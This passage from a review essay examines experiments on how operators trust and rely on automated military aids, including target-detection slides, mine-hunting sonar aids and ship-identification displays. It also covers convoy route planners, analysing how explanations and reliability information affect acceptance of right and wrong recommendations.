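Besides the order of advice, the studies differed in what students had to decide. In one, students judged each slide already knowing the aid's verdict, while in the others they chose whether to be paid for a batch of their own answers or the aid's. The same student might use the aid on a difficult slide and still prefer to be paid for their own work. Answering before seeing the advice does not reliably prevent overtrust, since participants in Holbrook's drone-strike experiments answered first and still deferred to the robot in most disagreements. Later experiments tested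 the order of advice more directly, under deadlines.

Telling students after each slide, or at the end, that the aid was outperforming them did more to reduce under-reliance. According to *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis*, under-reliance disappeared when students received continuous feedback on how the aid compared with them but did not see its individual decisions. They apparently accepted more readily that the aid was better when they could not see its mistakes.

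### Why a good aid loses trust

Dzindolet and colleagues explain this by proposing that people rely on an aid when they believe it is more reliable than they are. People can misjudge both sides of that comparison, because they tend to overrate their own performance and that of an aid they have not yet used. When the researchers told students that an imperfect aid would help them with 200 slides, the students expected it to make 14 errors on average. Students who were told that a previous participant would help them expected that person to make 46.

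An aid that is right 90% of the time will make 20 errors on 200 slides, which is a good record but worse than the students expected. Some of these errors will look foolish, such as reporting "absent" when the soldier is in plain view. A student, however, may miss a well-hidden soldier without ever finding out. Because students see the aid's errors more readily than their own, the comparison can favour the student even when the aid is much better.

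Harder tasks do not necessarily increase reliance on an aid. *Transparent systems, opaque results* describes two opposing effects of difficulty. People may rely on the aid more because they doubt themselves, or less because they notice it making more errors. Which effect is stronger presumably depends on how easily they can recognise the errors.

Under the framework, reliance also depends on effort. Fatigue, boredom and competing tasks should make people rely on an aid more, while high stakes should make them work harder and rely on it less. Dzindolet and colleagues cite flight-simulation experiments by Parasuraman and colleagues in which people over-relied on an automated monitor only if they had two other tasks to do by hand. Dzindolet's team speculates that misuse "may not exist at all" in combat, where errors can be lethal, and mentions Gulf War soldiers who said they had switched off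 their automated systems.

That is too optimistic for targeting staff. An officer reviewing many recommendations late in a shift has a lot at stake, but is also tired and has several other tasks. Dzindolet and colleagues acknowledge that the relative weight of the processes is unknown, so the framework can't be used to predict which of these would matter more. Their predictions are also inconsistent. They expect larger rewards and penalties to reduce the students' under-reliance on the aid, but the framework implies that people with more at stake will rely on themselves more.

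### What the explanation changed

If people abandon good aids because errors surprise them, explaining those errors might restore their trust. Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, tested this in three studies with Cameron University students and the Fort Sill slides. Students initially considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. After watching it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids unless the researchers had explained why an aid might err.

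According to the literature review *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), the explanation was that the detector looked for forms resembling a person, and that other things, such as "shading from a tree", could resemble one too. Some students worked with an aid that made half as many errors as they did, and others with one that made twice as many. Students who knew why the aid might err trusted and relied on it more, even when that trust was unwarranted.

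For a student who would make 40 errors on 200 slides, the better aid would make 20 and the worse one 80. Over ten paid trials, the student could expect eight correct answers alone, nine with the better aid and six with the worse one. The explanation made the aid's errors understandable without indicating how many to expect, so the same explanation would help a student who had been wrongly rejecting the better aid and harm one whom it persuaded to use the worse aid.

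The result is good evidence that an explanation can increase both trust and reliance regardless of the aid's quality. It is not direct evidence about whether explanations help operators catch errors. In the earlier studies, participants made a single choice between their own answers and the aid's. That measure cannot distinguish being more willing to accept the aid's answers from being better at telling which ones are right.

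### Excusing errors or predicting them

The mechanism that fits the framework is that explanations excuse the aid's errors. People who expect near-perfect performance take an error as a sign that the aid is generally poor. Once they know that shadows can cause errors, they find the error understandable and count it less heavily against the aid. They therefore keep trusting it, whether or not that trust is warranted.

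But knowing why an aid makes errors could also help people predict them. Suppose an aid reports a soldier in each of 100 photographs and is right on 80. Forty of the photographs show heavy tree shade, and the aid is wrong on 15 of these. The other 60 show open ground, and it is wrong on five. Someone who knows that shadows cause errors can treat the aid's reports as 92% reliable on open ground and 63% reliable in shade.

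| | Accepts every report | Looks again where there is shade |
|---|---|---|
| Right reports accepted (of 80) | 80 | 75 |
| Wrong reports accepted (of 20) | 20 | 10 |
| Correct decisions | 80 | 85 |

In this invented case, the operator looks again at the shaded photographs, catches ten of the 15 errors and wrongly rejects five correct reports. F falls from 100% to 50%, while H falls only from 100% to about 94%. The same sentence about shadows could lead another operator to excuse all 20 errors and keep accepting every report.

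The 2003 result suggests that students used the reason more to excuse the aid's errors than to predict them. Students who used it to predict errors should have become more selective about when to trust the aid, and selective students would probably not have placed unwarranted trust in an aid that made twice as many errors as they did. But the task gave them little chance to be selective, because they would have had to remember whether a slide contained deep shade after seeing it for less than a second. The reason also explained only why the aid reported soldiers who were not there, so it did not help with soldiers the aid had missed.

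A vague explanation of an aid's mistakes can even lead people to dismiss evidence against the aid. A student who knows that shadows cause mistakes may blame a shadow for an error on open ground. That student would then see every new error as support for the explanation, although some errors should count against the aid.

A better test would let participants study each photograph and would compare how much they rely on the aid for shaded and open slides. If they use the explanation to predict errors, they should reject more "present" verdicts in shade and perhaps accept more on open ground. If they use it only to excuse the aid's errors, acceptance should rise about equally in both. Another group could receive a plausible but false reason. If that restored as much trust as the true one, the benefit would depend little on understanding the aid.

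The Fort Sill finding is therefore a strong warning about explanations that give a general reason for an aid's mistakes which the operator cannot easily apply to the case at hand. In a military version, officers would be told that an aid sometimes confuses pipe lorries with rocket launchers, then shown drone footage too poor to tell the two apart. The briefing may increase their trust in the aid without helping them reject any wrong labels.

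### Telling people how often an aid errs

Researchers can also tell people how often an aid is wrong, without saying why. The Fort Sill students who saw the verdict first had this information but still relied on good and poor aids alike. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands had more success with this approach in an experiment with a simulated device for preventing friendly fire (*Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, 2009).

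The device on the shooter's rifle sends a signal, and a blue light means that a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet has replied. A red light means only that there was no reply. The target may be an enemy, or a friend's transponder may have failed. The trust questionnaire, which *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) reproduces, had separate questions about whether participants could trust blue lights to indicate soldiers and red lights to indicate terrorists.

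Each of the 24 participants used the aid at different levels of reliability, and half of them learnt what the levels were. Wang and colleagues measured reliance by how far the aid changed participants' response bias, meaning their readiness to shoot. Those who knew the reliability adjusted their bias more appropriately. One likely reason the result differs from Fort Sill is that these participants experienced more than one level and could compare the figures, while each Fort Sill student had only one aid and one figure.

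In a doctoral dissertation, Randall Spain (2009) asked 115 participants to find hidden targets in simulated radar images with advice from an imperfect aid. The aid's stated confidence and whether it was described as an expert or a novice both affected how much participants trusted it and complied with its advice.

Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, varied the kind of error an aid made but kept the number of errors the same. Seventy people from a Canadian university looked for mines in sonar images of the seabed, first alone and later with an aid that drew a rectangle around anything it classified as a mine. Each participant used two settings of the aid, both right on 83% of images. One setting produced few false alarms but missed more mines, and the other missed few mines but produced more false alarms.

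| | Low false-alarm setting | High false-alarm setting |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms (50 images without a mine) | 6 | 12 |
| Missed mines (50 images with a mine) | 11 | 5 |
| Rectangles that marked a mine | 87% | 79% |
| Unmarked images that contained a mine | 20% | 12% |

All participants learnt that the aid was imperfect and saw examples of its errors, but only half were told which setting was in use and what its false-alarm rate was. Those participants trusted the aid more, whether the rate was low or high. Knocton and colleagues regard this as support for disclosure. Equal trust in the two settings was reasonable, since their overall accuracy was the same. But the experiment had no standard for how much trust 83% accuracy warrants, so its results don't show whether the informed group trusted the aid too much or the uninformed group trusted it too little.

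The script's wording makes it harder to attribute the extra trust to accurate knowledge. The script gave the aid's false alarm rate as 24% or 12% "of the trials", but those were the rates on images without a mine, and the rates across all images were 12% and 6%. Taken literally, the script overstated the false alarms by a factor of two, yet people still trusted the aid more. It also attributed the setting to their commander, which gave participants something like a reason for the false alarms. They may have found the false alarms easier to accept because someone had apparently chosen them, which would resemble the excuse at Fort Sill.

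Disclosure had a more useful effect on behaviour. Knocton and colleagues calculated response bias by applying the formula for c to reports of a mine instead of acceptances of advice, so a lower value means a greater readiness to report one. Uninformed participants' bias fell from 1.12 with the low setting to 1.01 with the high one. They reported mines more readily because the aid did, although mines were no more common. The informed group's bias barely changed, from 1.12 to 1.09. They trusted the aid more but copied its change of threshold less, which is a good reason not to infer over-reliance from a trust score.

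Disclosure did not improve sensitivity, the ability to tell images with mines from images without them. The aid itself also added little. Participants were right on 81% and 82% of images with it, compared with 84% when they worked alone after some practice. Their sensitivity was significantly lower with the high false-alarm setting than in that unaided round. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* likewise found that automatic cues did not improve detection of undersea threats at times of day when people were alert.

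A fixed error rate can help an operator decide how much weight to give the aid overall, but it applies equally to every rectangle, so it cannot help the operator pick out the wrong ones. It is therefore unsurprising that disclosing it left sensitivity unchanged. The false-alarm rate is also poorly suited to setting a general threshold, because an operator looking at a rectangle needs to know the chance that it marks a mine. That chance was 87% or 79% in this experiment, but it also depends on how common mines are. In waters where only one image in 100 contains a mine, about 4% of the rectangles drawn at the high setting would be correct. Knocton and colleagues suggest that future studies disclose the chance that a rectangle is correct instead of the false-alarm rate.

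Reliability information can be more specific if it changes with circumstances and appears with the identification it concerns. *Beyond Identity* (Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson, 2011) compared four ways of displaying such information in a combat-identification aid. Participants relied on the aid more appropriately when a single symbol showed both its reliability and the target's identity than when the two appeared separately. They also told targets apart better when a random mesh pattern showed the reliability than when a pie chart did, though in a second experiment with still scenes this advantage was limited to lower levels of reliability. Because the study compared displays with one another, it does not show how much the information itself helped. It does suggest that the way a display presents an aid's uncertainty can affect how well operators tell targets apart, as well as their general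 readiness to shoot.

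## Showing the evidence for a classification: fighter pilots and maritime surveillance

The Fort Sill students learnt the general reason for their aid's mistakes but had to guess when it applied. A display that shows the evidence for a particular classification gives the operator something to check at that moment. In a Swedish experiment, fighter pilots classified more objects correctly with such a display. In an Australian experiment, staff at a defence laboratory accepted more of the correct recommendations about ships but caught no more of the wrong ones, probably because the evidence shown could not reveal the aid's mistakes.

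### Sensor values for fighter pilots

The fighter pilots took part in a 2014 experiment by the Swedish researcher Helldin. *Agent Transparency for Intelligent Target Identification in the Maritime Domain* (Chan, 2017) compares this experiment with the Australian results. Helldin tested three displays. The first showed only text about the object. The second added the class that the aid suggested. The third also showed graphs of the sensor values behind the suggestion, with historic values and their uncertainty.

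The pilots made the most correct classifications and trusted the aid most with the third display. They took longer with either aided display than without the aid, perhaps because they formed their own view and then compared it with the suggestion. They were equally confident in their decisions with every display, but reported a slightly higher workload with the third.

According to Chan, the fuller display helped the pilots both when the aid was right and when it was wrong, as Sullivan's argument would predict. It is less clear whether they did better because they understood the aid. The third display had much more information than the others, as Helldin acknowledged, and a pilot could have used the graphs to classify the object while ignoring the suggestion. A fourth display with the graphs but no suggestion would have distinguished between these explanations. An air force might not care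 which is true, provided pilots catch the errors, but a designer would want to know whether to show the aid's reasoning or just better data about the target.

The pilots were also new to the aid, and they generally thought that with longer training it would help them make better decisions faster and with more confidence. Training reduced errors and response times on related tasks in *Cognitive reinforcement for aircrew coordination with autonomous collaborative platforms in next-generation fighters*, but that experiment did not test explanations. Helldin's doctoral thesis, *Transparency for future semi-automated systems*, which covers several kinds of work, concludes that transparency can improve performance and help people adjust their trust, though it may also increase workload and slow decisions. The aircraft maker Saab later led a project on fighter automation that explains itself. Vinnova's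 *Self-Explanatory Automation for Fighter Aircraft* reports that the project reached its intended technical maturity by 2023, but technical maturity does not measure pilots' decisions.

Showing uncertainty can also change which mistakes people make. Chan cites another 2014 experiment from the Swedish group, by Riveiro and colleagues, in which operators who saw uncertainty information made fewer attempts at a final identification, without taking longer or reporting a heavier workload. They were also more likely to label a target as suspect, possibly because they were considering the worst case. Reluctance to make a final identification is a useful safeguard, but labelling more targets as suspect protects civilians only if it leads to a closer look, and endangers them if it leads towards an attack.

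### Three levels of transparency

Chan based the Australian displays on a model from the US Army Research Laboratory. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) proposed the model as a guide for designers in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*. The model, usually called SAT, sorts what a display can show about an automated agent into three levels. Level 1 covers the agent's current state, its goals and the action it proposes. Level 2 covers the reasoning behind the proposal and the constraints that shaped it. Level 3 covers predicted consequences, including the chance of failure and how uncertain the prediction is.

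The levels of the SAT model mirror Endsley's older theory of situation awareness, meaning a person's knowledge of a changing environment. In that theory, people first perceive the elements of a situation, then understand what they mean together, and then anticipate what will happen next, with each step depending on the one before. The SAT levels don't build on each other in this way, so an operator in a hurry might need only the proposal and its predicted outcome, without the reasoning.

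Chen and colleagues stress that they do not expect trust to rise with transparency, because people should trust an agent less if a display reveals that it is unreliable. They want operators to accept an agent's correct suggestions and override its wrong ones, which means a higher H and a lower F. They also distinguish following an agent's suggestion from relying on the agent alone for information. An operator may accept a recommendation after consulting intelligence reports or without looking at anything else, and a record of acceptances will not show which. In Chan's experiment, participants could catch an error only by checking other sources.

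### Identifying ships

The 27 participants worked for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group. They were civilians with little or no experience of identifying ships, although most had degrees and could program. They had to protect Australian waters by identifying vessels as friendly, neutral or suspect, using a list of suspicious behaviours and a decision tree.

The left half of the screen was a radar display showing the vessels' positions, a shipping lane and the boundary of Australia's exclusive economic zone. On the right, one panel showed what the selected vessel broadcast about itself, such as its type, port of registry, and current and maximum speed. Another panel showed the aid's recommendation, which was based on a drone's camera, radar and electronic sensor. Only this last panel differed between the three displays.

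| Display | Contents of the aid's panel | SAT levels |
|---|---|---|
| Indicators | Recommendation, with a coloured indicator for each of three kinds of evidence: appearance, speed and course, and electronic signals | 1 |
| Reasons | The same, plus written reasons for each kind of evidence | 1 and 2 |
| Predictions | The same, plus written predictions for each kind of evidence | 1, 2 and 3 |

A green indicator meant no threat, yellow meant no information and red meant a possible threat. Even the simplest display therefore gave some explanation by showing which evidence pointed towards danger. Chan compared more explanation with less, and did not include a round without the aid. The predictions also omitted the uncertainty that the SAT model places at Level 3.

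After about 45 minutes of training with feedback, each participant used all three displays, in an order that varied between participants. With each display they identified two practice vessels and then 20 that counted. The aid identified 14 of these 20 correctly. Chan chose this 70% reliability because earlier research had found that a less reliable aid is worse than none, while a very reliable one might encourage over-reliance.

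| | Indicators | Reasons | Predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 83.9% | 93.7% | 97.6% |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 14.2% | 21.6% | 15.4% |
| Wrong recommendations correctly rejected | 82.7% | 75.9% | 81.5% |
| Correct identifications, of 20 | 16.7 | 17.7 | 18.6 |
| d′ | 1.99 | 2.23 | 2.66 |
| c | −0.01 | −0.33 | −0.34 |
| Time to accept a right recommendation | 24.8 s | 24.0 s | 27.4 s |
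| Time to reject a wrong recommendation | 25.6 s | 33.1 s | 33.0 s |

The second and third rows do not add up to 100% because participants occasionally rejected a wrong recommendation and then chose another wrong identity.

### Better performance with no more errors caught

Chan concludes that transparency improved performance. Participants correctly identified about two more vessels in every 20 with the fullest display than with the simplest, and their d′ was a third higher. All the improvement came from accepting more of the right recommendations. Of the 378 that the group saw with each display, they accepted 369 with the fullest and 317 with the simplest. They were no better at rejecting wrong recommendations, accepting 25 of 162 with the fullest display and 23 of 162 with the simplest.

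This is possible because a change in either z(H) or z(F) can widen the gap between them. Calculated from the group's average rates, z(H) doubled from 0.99 to 1.98, while z(F) barely changed, from −1.07 to −1.02. Participants distinguished right recommendations from wrong ones better in the sense that their responses to the two differed more.

The same change also explains the fall in c, because when F is constant, any increase in z(H) raises d′ by the full amount and lowers c by half of it. Chan reports that participants became both more sensitive to the aid's accuracy and more willing to accept its recommendations, but these findings largely describe the same change in behaviour.

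Part of the fall in c may come from Chan's adjustment to rates of 0% and 100%. With 14 right and six wrong recommendations, the adjustment gives a flawless participant a c of −0.18, as if that person leaned towards acceptance. More participants probably needed the adjustment as acceptance of right recommendations approached 100%.

In signal detection theory, the higher d′ is a gain in skill, which participants used entirely to accept more right recommendations. If they had kept their original threshold, the group's average rates imply that with the fullest display they would have accepted about 6% of the wrong recommendations and still accepted about 93% of the right ones. Simply telling participants to be stricter might therefore have helped them use the extra explanation to catch more errors.

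The way Chan created the errors makes this unlikely. The aid always analysed its own data correctly, but it was wrong when the ship's radar or the vessel's broadcast contained something that the drone's sensors had missed. For example, the drone's camera might show a fishing boat moving at an ordinary speed, leading the aid to recommend "neutral", while the vessel's broadcast describes it as a tanker. Every reason in the aid's panel would be true, and the evidence against the recommendation would be in the panel below.

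Chan's participants may have read the reasons to settle their doubts about a recommendation and separately checked the rest of the screen for anything that contradicted it, rather than forming the single impression that the theory assumes. If so, more reasons would help settle doubts but do little to help people find contradictions. A stricter threshold would then lose correct recommendations without catching many more errors. A note beside the reasons, such as "radar and broadcast data not checked", might help people find the errors directly.

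Fielded aids can fail in the same way. If a database lists a building as a weapons store and nobody has recorded that a family has moved in, an accurate account of the aid's reasoning will make the recommendation look sound. Helldin's graphs may have worked better partly because they let pilots compare the suggestion with measurements of the object. Such a comparison can expose a bad match, though it also wouldn't help if no sensor had recorded the relevant fact.

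### What six wrong recommendations can show

Written reasons alone produced worse results than the fullest display. With them, participants accepted 37 more right recommendations than with the indicators, but also 12 more wrong ones. Anyone who considers approving a wrong recommendation more than about three times as bad as rejecting a right one would therefore prefer the indicators. When the predictions were added, participants accepted ten fewer wrong recommendations than with reasons alone, even though the predictions did not cover the information the aid lacked.

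These differences may be due to chance. Each participant saw only six wrong recommendations per display, so a single decision changed that person's rate of correct rejection by 17 percentage points, and none of the differences in rejecting or accepting wrong recommendations was statistically significant. Treating the scores for the simplest and fullest displays as independent gives a 95% interval of about −14 to +12 points for the change in correct rejections. The results are therefore compatible with the fullest display either noticeably helping or noticeably hindering people in catching errors. The experiment does show that overall accuracy and d′ can clearly improve without any visible improvement in catching errors.

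The evidence about correct recommendations is firmer. The increase from 83.9% to 97.6% was large and highly significant. The last step, from 93.7% to 97.6%, only just reached statistical significance, and Chan did not adjust for multiple comparisons.

### Trust and slower rejections

Participants' trust in the aid's analysis of information rose from 4.76 with the indicators to 5.22 with the predictions, on a seven-point scale. Their trust in its recommendations rose less, from 4.22 to 4.53, and the increase was not significant. Chan points out that participants were right to trust the analysis more, since it was always accurate, while the recommendations were wrong 30% of the time. Trust rose mainly where it was warranted, so there is little sign here that explanations caused overtrust, although participants still accepted about one in seven of the wrong recommendations.

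Participants took more than seven seconds longer to reject a wrong recommendation when the aid gave reasons. They did not take significantly longer to accept a correct one, despite the extra text. Chan suggests that the reasons helped them understand a correct recommendation faster, which made up for the time spent reading. When participants wanted to overrule the aid, they may have examined its reasons more carefully, or felt that they needed a stronger argument to reject a recommendation that came with them. Chan cites research showing that people give more weight to evidence for what they already believe than to evidence against it.

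Participants did not report a higher workload with the fuller displays, which counts against the idea that they accepted more recommendations because the text overloaded them. Chan acknowledges that eye movements or pupil size might have revealed effort that the questionnaire missed. Participants had no time limit, although Chan asked them to be both quick and accurate. Under a deadline, seven extra seconds might determine whether an operator rejects an error at all.

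### Boxes and threat estimates in a soldier's view

A headset has much less space than a ship's console to show the reasons for a classification. The US Army is developing augmented-reality displays, which overlay graphics on what a soldier sees, to mark possible targets and perhaps estimate how threatening they are. Gardony and colleagues tested simulated versions on serving soldiers in virtual reality. A figure walked along a street towards the participant, wearing camouflage that mixed friendly and enemy patterns in varying proportions. Participants had to decide which side the figure was on while also reporting any civilian who appeared in a nearby window.

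In *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality* (2022), 40 soldiers had to tell friend from enemy with a yellow box around the figure, a soft glow around it, or no marking. The markings made little difference to their accuracy, which is unsurprising because a box shows where to look but not whose uniform the figure is wearing. The markings also had little effect on whether soldiers noticed the civilians. This is mildly reassuring, since earlier research had suggested that a conspicuous box can draw attention away from everything outside it.

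For a second experiment, reported in *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition* (2024), Gardony, Whitig and Okano added an estimate of how likely the figure was to be an enemy. They showed it either as a bar that filled up as the estimate rose or as a row of ten dots. The estimate fluctuated several times a second and became steadier and more accurate as the figure approached.

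The researchers expected the estimates to improve accuracy and the dots to work best. Among the 29 soldiers whose data they analysed, neither version clearly changed the overall error rate. A difference did appear for figures who wore an unmixed pattern and started 75 metres away, where the pattern was hard to see.

| Distant figures in unmixed camouflage | Box alone | Box and bar | Box and dots |
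|---|---|---|---|
| "Enemy" answers that were wrong | 18% | 39% | 33% |
| "Friendly" answers that were wrong | 38% | 39% | 37% |

With the box alone, the soldiers were more often right when they called someone an enemy than when they called someone friendly. Gardony and colleagues attribute this caution about calling someone an enemy to military training in avoiding friendly fire. With either estimate, the caution disappeared and the "friendly" answers did not become more accurate. When the figure started at 50 metres, at most about 10% of "enemy" answers were wrong with any display. The researchers infer that soldiers trust their own eyes when they can see well and trust the aid when they cannot.

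If the figures are right, the estimates roughly doubled the share of "enemy" answers that were given for friendly soldiers, but the evidence for this is weak. The 95% intervals for the box alone (6% to 34%) and the dots (20% to 47%) overlap, and the published interval for the bar must be a misprint because it does not contain the bar's point estimate. Gardony and colleagues compared "enemy" with "friendly" answers within each display but did not test the displays against one another.

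Still, the pattern is worrying because the estimate was least accurate at long range, where the soldiers seem to have relied on it most. They answered after 3.3 seconds on average, so they seldom waited for it to improve. The drone-strike volunteers who had only a faint memory to go on also deferred heavily to advice. Displaying uncertainty may therefore do little to restrain people who have nothing better to consult. A programming error made the response times hard to interpret, so the experiment cannot show whether the estimates also slowed the soldiers.

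### Accuracy and agreement in later research

Reviews of transparency research are mostly favourable. Shortly before Chan finished, Bhaskara (2017) reviewed five experiments for the same defence organisation in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency*. Information about an agent's reasoning generally improved performance, but in some cases adding more made it worse. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) found a broadly beneficial trend across 17 experiments, about half of them military. The results were promising for people who respond to an agent's proposals, as operators of targeting aids do. Many of these experiments involved planning routes or supervising vehicles, where a wrong proposal is often just an inferior plan.

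Improved performance in such reviews does not necessarily mean fewer approved errors. *Transparent systems, opaque results* cites a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues in which transparency greatly improved accuracy but also made people depend more on automation. Chan's participants showed how both can happen when the aid is usually right. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* notes that in some studies, transparency instead made people use automation less accurately by biasing them towards agreeing with it.

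Later experiments also suggest that showing operators an aid's evidence and reasons may have different effects from showing them its confidence. An Australian study of uncrewed vehicles gives its main result in its title, *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use, but automation confidence information does not*. The students in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, who steered a simulated ship away from collisions, also gained nothing from seeing how confident their aid was. However, reliability information did help people adjust their readiness to shoot in the rifle-aid experiment by Wang and colleagues.

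## Showing an agent's reasoning: convoy and unmanned-vehicle experiments

The aid's reasons in Chan's ship experiment probably failed to help people catch its errors because those errors lay outside the evidence it displayed. Military researchers have also tested explanations in route planning and vehicle control, where a software agent proposes a plan and a person approves it. The operator in these tasks usually had everything needed to catch a mistake, but the results still differ widely. In one US Army experiment, adding a reason a few words long cut acceptance of wrong suggestions by almost two-thirds. In an Australian experiment, a display that exposed the aid's mistakes in detail did not change the number people caught.

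### A convoy and its route planner

*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes two experiments for the US Army Research Laboratory, each with 60 people recruited through a university in Florida. Their average age was 21. Each participant rode in one vehicle of a simulated convoy that also included a drone and an unmanned ground vehicle. The convoy followed a planned route through a town, and icons on a map marked possible hazards such as a roadside bomb, fog or heavy traffic. When the convoy came near one, an agent called RoboLeader suggested a detour, and the participant accepted it or kept to the planned route.

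RoboLeader made 18 suggestions over three half-hour missions, of which 12 were right and six wrong. Participants could tell which were right from their commander's text messages, which confirmed that a hazard was real or reported that it had cleared. These messages were mixed with others meant for different units. Participants also had to watch camera feeds for threats and answer questions about the situation. They had 15 seconds to acknowledge a suggestion, but the simulation then paused, so they had no deadline for deciding.

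The researchers divided the participants in each experiment into three groups of 20. One group saw only the suggestion. Another also saw the reason for it, such as a potential bomb on the route. The last group saw the reason and how many hours earlier RoboLeader had received the information.

In the sparse-map experiment, the map showed hazards only on the planned route. In the full-map experiment, it also showed hazards on the detour, and the reasons listed every hazard and how heavily RoboLeader had weighed it.

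### A few words of explanation

The table gives the results with the sparse map. The percentages, d′ and c are calculated from each group's average counts.

| Sparse map | No reasons | Reasons | Reasons and report times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions accepted, of 6 | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
| The same as a share (F) | 54% | 19% | 44% |
| Right suggestions accepted (H) | 93% | 91% | 94% |
| d′ | 1.36 | 2.21 | 1.68 |
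| c | −0.79 | −0.23 | −0.69 |
| People who caught all six errors, of 20 | 2 | 9 | 6 |
| Time to decide on a wrong suggestion | 7.6 s | 7.2 s | 7.9 s |
| Trust score (12 to 84) | 58.6 | 54.4 | 61.6 |

With reasons alone, participants accepted far fewer wrong suggestions and almost as many right ones, as Sullivan's argument for explanations predicts. They also took no longer to decide. This result is much better evidence for explanations than Chan's, where the whole gain came from accepting more right recommendations.

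The most likely explanation for the difference is that a reason such as "potential bomb" named the hazard that the commander's message had confirmed or cleared, which reminded participants which message to think of. Chan's reasons did not point participants to the evidence against a wrong recommendation. Neither experiment tested this, but it would explain why such a short reason had so large an effect when the hazard was already on everyone's map.

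The group that caught the most errors trusted RoboLeader least, although only its difference from the group with report times was statistically significant. It also rated RoboLeader less usable than either other group did. A designer who chose a display by these ratings would have rejected the one whose users caught the most errors. At Fort Sill, giving people a reason raised their trust whether or not the aid deserved it, whereas here it seems to have made them more critical.

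The averages also hide large differences between participants. Six of the 20 who saw no reasons accepted every wrong suggestion, as did two of those who saw report times, but nobody who saw only the reasons did.

### Why report times made things worse

Adding the age of the information removed most of the benefit, which gives some reason to doubt that showing an old date will make operators question a target. Wright and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity. They had told participants what the time meant but not how to use it, and a four-hour-old report of a bomb might be either out of date or still the best information available.

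They also suggest that the extra information overloaded people. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) likewise judged, in their eye-movement paper *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Complacent Behavior*, that participants shown the most reasoning were probably overwhelmed, while those shown none were complacent. Overload is hard to believe in the sparse-map experiment, where the only extra information was a single number. Participants who saw it reported less time pressure and frustration than those shown reasons alone, and their overall workload was no higher.

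The instructions may have mattered more. The researchers had told participants in the sparse-map experiment that the detour was at least as safe as the planned route. Accepting a wrong suggestion therefore meant a needless detour at worst, while rejecting a right one could mean driving into a bomb, so anyone unsure had good reason to accept. The complacency that Wright and colleagues report may partly have been caution, and an ambiguous report time would have left more people unsure. For an operator who is unsure about a target, by contrast, accepting the recommendation is the dangerous choice.

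### When people knew more about the route

With the full map, reasons had little effect. None of the differences between the groups in accepting or rejecting suggestions was statistically significant.

| Full map | No reasons | Reasons | Reasons and report times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions accepted, of 6 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.50 |
| The same as a share (F) | 17% | 15% | 25% |
| Right suggestions accepted (H) | 69% | 68% | 74% |
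| d′ | 1.46 | 1.51 | 1.32 |
| c | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| Time to decide on a wrong suggestion | 11.1 s | 11.5 s | 12.3 s |

Among people who saw no reasons, those with the sparse map accepted 54% of wrong suggestions and 93% of right ones, while those with the full map accepted 17% and 69%. On average, a participant with the full map accepted about two fewer wrong suggestions and rejected about three more right ones. Wright and colleagues take this as strong evidence that knowing more about the surroundings reduces complacency, even without reasons. But sensitivity was almost the same with both maps, so the full map seems to have made people warier of RoboLeader without making them much better at judging it.

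The researchers partly concede this and warn that the two experiments are not directly comparable. The full map showed two hazards on the detour and one on the planned route, which gave people more grounds to reject the suggestion. The agent's reasons were also longer and included weights, so more than one thing had changed.

The researchers had hoped to use response times to separate complacency from honest mistakes, because they expected complacent people to decide quickly. The times suggest that both occurred. With the sparse map, people who saw reasons took an average of 6.1 seconds to accept a wrong suggestion, compared with 8.0 seconds for people who saw none. With the full map, people who saw reasons took 14.4 seconds to accept a wrong suggestion, about three seconds longer than to reject one correctly, which may mean they struggled to reconcile the evidence. The three-second difference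 was not significant, and each average came from only 11 or 12 people. Still, an armed force would need different remedies for complacency and confusion, and it cannot distinguish them by counting approved errors.

Some people may benefit from seeing an agent's reasons more than others. In the full-map experiment, participants who scored low on a questionnaire about complacency towards automation caught more errors than high scorers, but only when they saw reasons. This is weak support for screening operators with the questionnaire. High scorers also rejected more correct suggestions and reported less trust in RoboLeader, so the questionnaire can't simply have measured a tendency to defer, and one of the comparisons included only five low scorers.

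The fullest explanations may have made people worse at spotting threats on the camera feeds. With the full map, people who saw report times spotted 40 threats on average, compared with 48 for those who saw reasons alone, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Measures of accepted recommendations would miss such a decline, which would matter for an operator who must both review recommendations and watch for unflagged danger.

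### Choosing between unmanned vehicles

In other experiments, people chose how to use several unmanned vehicles with an agent's advice. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports that Mercado and colleagues (2016) and Stowers and colleagues (2020) both found that people used the advice more accurately when they saw more of the reasoning, without taking longer or reporting more work. Trust and usability ratings also rose. Both teams also tested statements about uncertainty in the surroundings, such as uncertainty about how fog would affect a vehicle's speed. These statements can lead people to accept more correct advice.

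*Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016) reports tests of a similar interface. When the display showed uncertainty, performance rose and people relied more on key parts of the interface, but they seemed to find it less usable. *Human-Autonomy Teaming And Agent Transparency* (2016) reports that in user tests of a multi-vehicle planner and of a robot that accompanies infantry, greater transparency improved the team's performance and brought people's trust closer to what the agent warranted.

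Later Australian work is less encouraging about errors. Bhaskara and colleagues found in 2021 that more transparency made people reject fewer wrong recommendations and made them worse at telling right ones from wrong ones. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, published in 2024, gives the most detailed numbers.

The 131 participants were undergraduates who each completed 200 missions. In every mission they chose between two vehicles by comparing travel time, fuel use and how easily an enemy could discover each one. They also had to consider how much each factor mattered in that mission and conditions such as rain along the route. An aid recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time. Participants had up to 25 seconds to decide and learnt after each mission whether they and the aid had been right.

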